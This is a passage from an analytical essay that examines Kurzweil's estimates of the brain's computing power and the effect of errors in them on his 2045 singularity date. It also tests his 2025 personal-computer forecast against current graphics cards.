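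The other two estimates can also be scaled by weight. At 10^4 cps per neuron, the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons need 7 × 10^14 cps. The cerebellum is about a tenth of the brain's mass, so the whole brain would need 7 × 10^15 cps. Kurzweil's 10^8 auditory neurons would take up about 3 cubic centimetres of cortex, or roughly 0.2 percent of the brain's weight, which gives a whole-brain estimate of 5 × 10^13 cps.

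| | As Kurzweil gave them | All by neurons | All by weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retina | 10^14 | 10^12 | 7.5 × 10^13 |
| Hearing | 10^14 | 10^14 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Cerebellum | 10^15 | 10^15 | 7 × 10^15 |
| Highest ÷ lowest | 10 | 1,000 | 140 |

The estimates agree to within a factor of ten only because Kurzweil mixed the two units. The factor of 1,000 is probably too large, because Merkle's 10^8 cells presumably include the light-sensitive ones, which Moravec left out. If a tenth of the cells do the processing, the factor is 100. There is no sign that Kurzweil mixed the units on purpose, since he took the retina estimate from Moravec.

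### Errors that agreement can't reveal

Each of the three models leaves out some of what its region does, so the estimates could agree and still all be too low.

The cerebellar figure also can't corroborate the functional method, because it is really a cell-level estimate.

Kurzweil may also have picked estimates that agreed. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* accuses him of cherry-picking, but the accusation concerns his charts of technological growth. Merkle's article is some evidence against it here. Besides the retina, Merkle tried two other methods:

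- He multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second, which gives 10^16 synapse operations per second.
- He assumed that the brain spends 10 watts on signalling and that moving a nerve impulse one millimetre takes 5 × 10^-15 joules. That allows 2 × 10^15 millimetres per second, and he guessed that an impulse passes about one synapse per millimetre.

He concluded that the brain's raw computing power is between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. Kurzweil's figures fall within that range, so he was not hiding a consensus on a very different number.

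A more serious kind of selection is that Kurzweil could choose only among regions researchers had already modeled. Researchers can model a region only if they understand it fairly well, and they understand orderly regions best. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* makes this point about the primary visual cortex, where a grid of neurons corresponds to the visual field, and calls it the "lowest hanging fruit". The retina, the auditory brainstem and the cerebellar cortex are orderly too. If less orderly regions need more computation per neuron, all three estimates are too low for the same reason.

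### How far each estimate can move

The earlier recalculations put the auditory estimate between 10^12 and 2 × 10^16, depending on which software and neurons one counts. The cerebellar estimate runs from 10^15 to 2 × 10^17, depending on the time step and the operations per update. The retina has the widest range. Its low end is the 10^12 above. For the high end, we can take the more demanding of the two neural networks that Carlsmith scaled up to a whole retina, at 10^14 FLOP/s, and multiply by Moravec's 75,000 to get 7.5 × 10^18.

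All three ranges include the values from 10^15 to 2 × 10^16, so the estimates don't contradict each other. But ranges this wide could easily overlap by chance, so the overlap is weak evidence that the true figure lies between those values.

### The working figure of 10^16

Kurzweil raised the figure from 10^14 or 10^15 to 10^16 for his forecasts because the reverse engineering of the brain was at an early stage. This was a sensible precaution that covers much of the uncertainty. The auditory estimate based on the brainstem and midbrain is only twice as high as 10^16, and scaling the Texas simulation by synapses gives a figure three times as high. Kurzweil's figure is also within the range of 10^13 to 10^17 that Carlsmith later found plausible in his report for Open Philanthropy.

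Kurzweil could have defended 10^16 without either model. His cell-level estimate gives 2 × 10^16 synaptic events per second before rounding. He gave the same number, "20 million billion", as the brain's calculations per second in Edge's *The Singularity*. Merkle's synapse count gives a similar figure, half as large, because it assumes ten times as many synapses working at a twentieth of the speed.

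This way of reaching 10^16 allows one calculation per synaptic event. Kurzweil's 10^19 allows a thousand per event, which he described as a reasonable upper bound, saying that most simulations use considerably fewer. So he gave a figure for readers who think the details of neurons matter.

### Checking the eight-year delay

Kurzweil also argued that even a large error would hardly change his predicted dates. In 2005 he thought the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every year. At that rate, a thousandfold underestimate would delay them by ten years, which he reduced to eight because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking.

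The arithmetic is consistent with his other forecasts. He expected personal computers to go from 10^9 cps in 2005 to 10^16 in 2025, which is about 23 doublings in 20 years, or one every 10.3 months. At that rate a factor of a thousand takes 8.6 years.

Growth has been slower than that. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. At the rate he projected, the increase by 2023 would have been about two million. He now gives a doubling time of about 16 months, which matches the 11,200. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blog review of the book, fits a line to 80 years of data in Kurzweil's chart and gets 18.4 months. (The last two points on the chart are Google chips that customers can only rent, so their prices are partly guesswork.)

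| If the brain estimate is too low by | Delay, Kurzweil in 2005 | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every 18.4 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a thousand | 8 years | 13 years | 15 years |
| a million | 15 years | 27 years | 31 years |
| a billion | 21 years | 40 years | 46 years |

Kurzweil's argument still works, but less well. A thousandfold error would move 2045 to about 2060, not 2053.

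The date also depends on a threshold that has nothing to do with the brain. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument, Kurzweil expected the computing power produced each year to match that of all living humans in the early 2030s. He put the singularity in the mid-2040s, when annual production would be a billion times greater than that of all living humans. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the threshold should be a billion. If each brain needs 10^19 cps instead of 10^16, the hardware produced each year in the mid-2040s would still exceed all human brains by a factor of a million, so someone who thought that was enough could keep the date of 2045.

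### What happened to the two arguments

Later estimates mostly did not use Watts's work or the Texas simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 figures start at 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons, and their cell-level figures start at 10^18. All of these models copy the brain's network in some detail, so the figures provide little evidence about whether 10^14 FLOP/s would be enough for a functional simulation. Around the time of the dispute described next, IBM's Dharmendra Modha estimated that simulating the human brain would take at least 3.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s and 3.2 petabytes of memory.

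In 2010 the biologist PZ Myers attacked Kurzweil's claims about reverse-engineering the brain. By then Kurzweil was using the cerebellum in an argument about the complexity of the brain's design, not its speed. He said that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, which limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He also said that researchers had already modelled, simulated and tested the cerebellum, and that it repeats a module of four neuron types about ten billion times.

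Skepticblog mostly sided with Myers. A brain develops in response to what it senses and does, so its design isn't finished before it interacts with its environment. The modules also aren't simply copies, because each connects differently to the rest of the brain and body. The number of modules looks wrong too if each includes a Purkinje cell, because the human-scale model on the K computer has only about 85 million of those cells.

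This objection matters less for the compute estimate, because a program can run the same equations for every module and store the different connections as data. Varied wiring therefore requires more memory but not necessarily more arithmetic. The objection is more serious for the claim that researchers had "tested" the cerebellum, because Mauk's group had tested a small circuit, almost entirely on one kind of blink.

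In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil replaced both arguments with a new one. A review at Fourmilab explains that he now took the brain's basic unit to be a module of around 100 neurons that recognizes a pattern. He assumed 300 million of these in the neocortex, each needing 3,000 calculations per cycle at 100 cycles per second:

3 × 10^8 × 3,000 × 100 = 9 × 10^13 cps

He rounded this to 10^14 and again pointed out that it agreed with Moravec. But 300 million modules of 100 neurons each would make 30 billion neurons, nearly twice the current estimate for the cortex. The 3,000 calculations are his own guess at what a module needs, and the total leaves out the cerebellum.

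According to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, Kurzweil's 2024 book uses 10^14 cps for the brain, a hundredth of his working figure in 2005. The review mentions the cerebellum only as a subject Kurzweil passes over quickly, and does not connect the new figure to the cerebellum or to Watts. It also reports a new fallback: if 10^14 cps is not enough, Kurzweil expects computers will soon be able to simulate the protein activity in every neuron.

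### The forecast for 2025

Kurzweil projected that a personal computer would reach 10^16 cps by 2025. He thought special-purpose chips, or borrowing the idle capacity of other computers on the internet, could bring this forward to about 2020. A list of his forecasts in Computerwoche gives the earlier date and a price of $1,000.

Whether he was right depends on the precision of the numbers. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for high-end home computers, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999. These are its approximate peak ratings:

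| Precision | Operations per second | Short of 10^16 by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64-bit | 1.6 × 10^12 | 6,000 times |
| 32-bit | 10^14 | 100 times |
| 4-bit | 1.7 × 10^15 | 6 times |
| 4-bit, skipping half the multiplications | 3.4 × 10^15 | 3 times |

Kurzweil didn't specify a precision, but the Blue Gene/L rating he compared with the brain was for 64-bit numbers. By that standard he was wrong by a factor of thousands. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, enough to run some neural networks but too few for most other calculations. Even a card twice as fast in 2026 would fall short in every row. Nvidia's DGX Station, a desktop machine for AI developers announced in 2025, is rated at up to 2 × 10^16 with 4-bit numbers, but it costs far more than an ordinary personal computer.

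The RTX 5090 also has only 32 gigabytes of memory. Kurzweil allowed 10^13 bits for a person's functional memory, about 40 times as much.

His forecast for supercomputers was much more accurate. He expected one to reach 10^16 cps early in the 2010s, and the K computer did so in 2011.

Dettmers (2015), a blog post by an AI researcher, notes that Kurzweil's date for brain-like computing power depends on two estimates, one of the brain's complexity and one of the growth in computing power. The hardware of 2025 is a test of only the second, because graphics cards would have cost the same whether the brain needed 10^13 or 10^19 cps. At 32-bit precision, the RTX 5090 has already reached the level of the brain if Kurzweil's 2024 figure of 10^14 cps is right, but it is a hundred times too slow if his 2005 figure is right.

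A home computer with 10^16 cps would not have settled the question either. A failure to match a person could be due to the software, and a success would show only that 10^16 is enough, since a better program might need far less. The K computer had the required speed and still took 578 seconds to simulate one second of a cerebellum. That simulation was at the cell level, so the result doesn't show how much computation a functional simulation would need.
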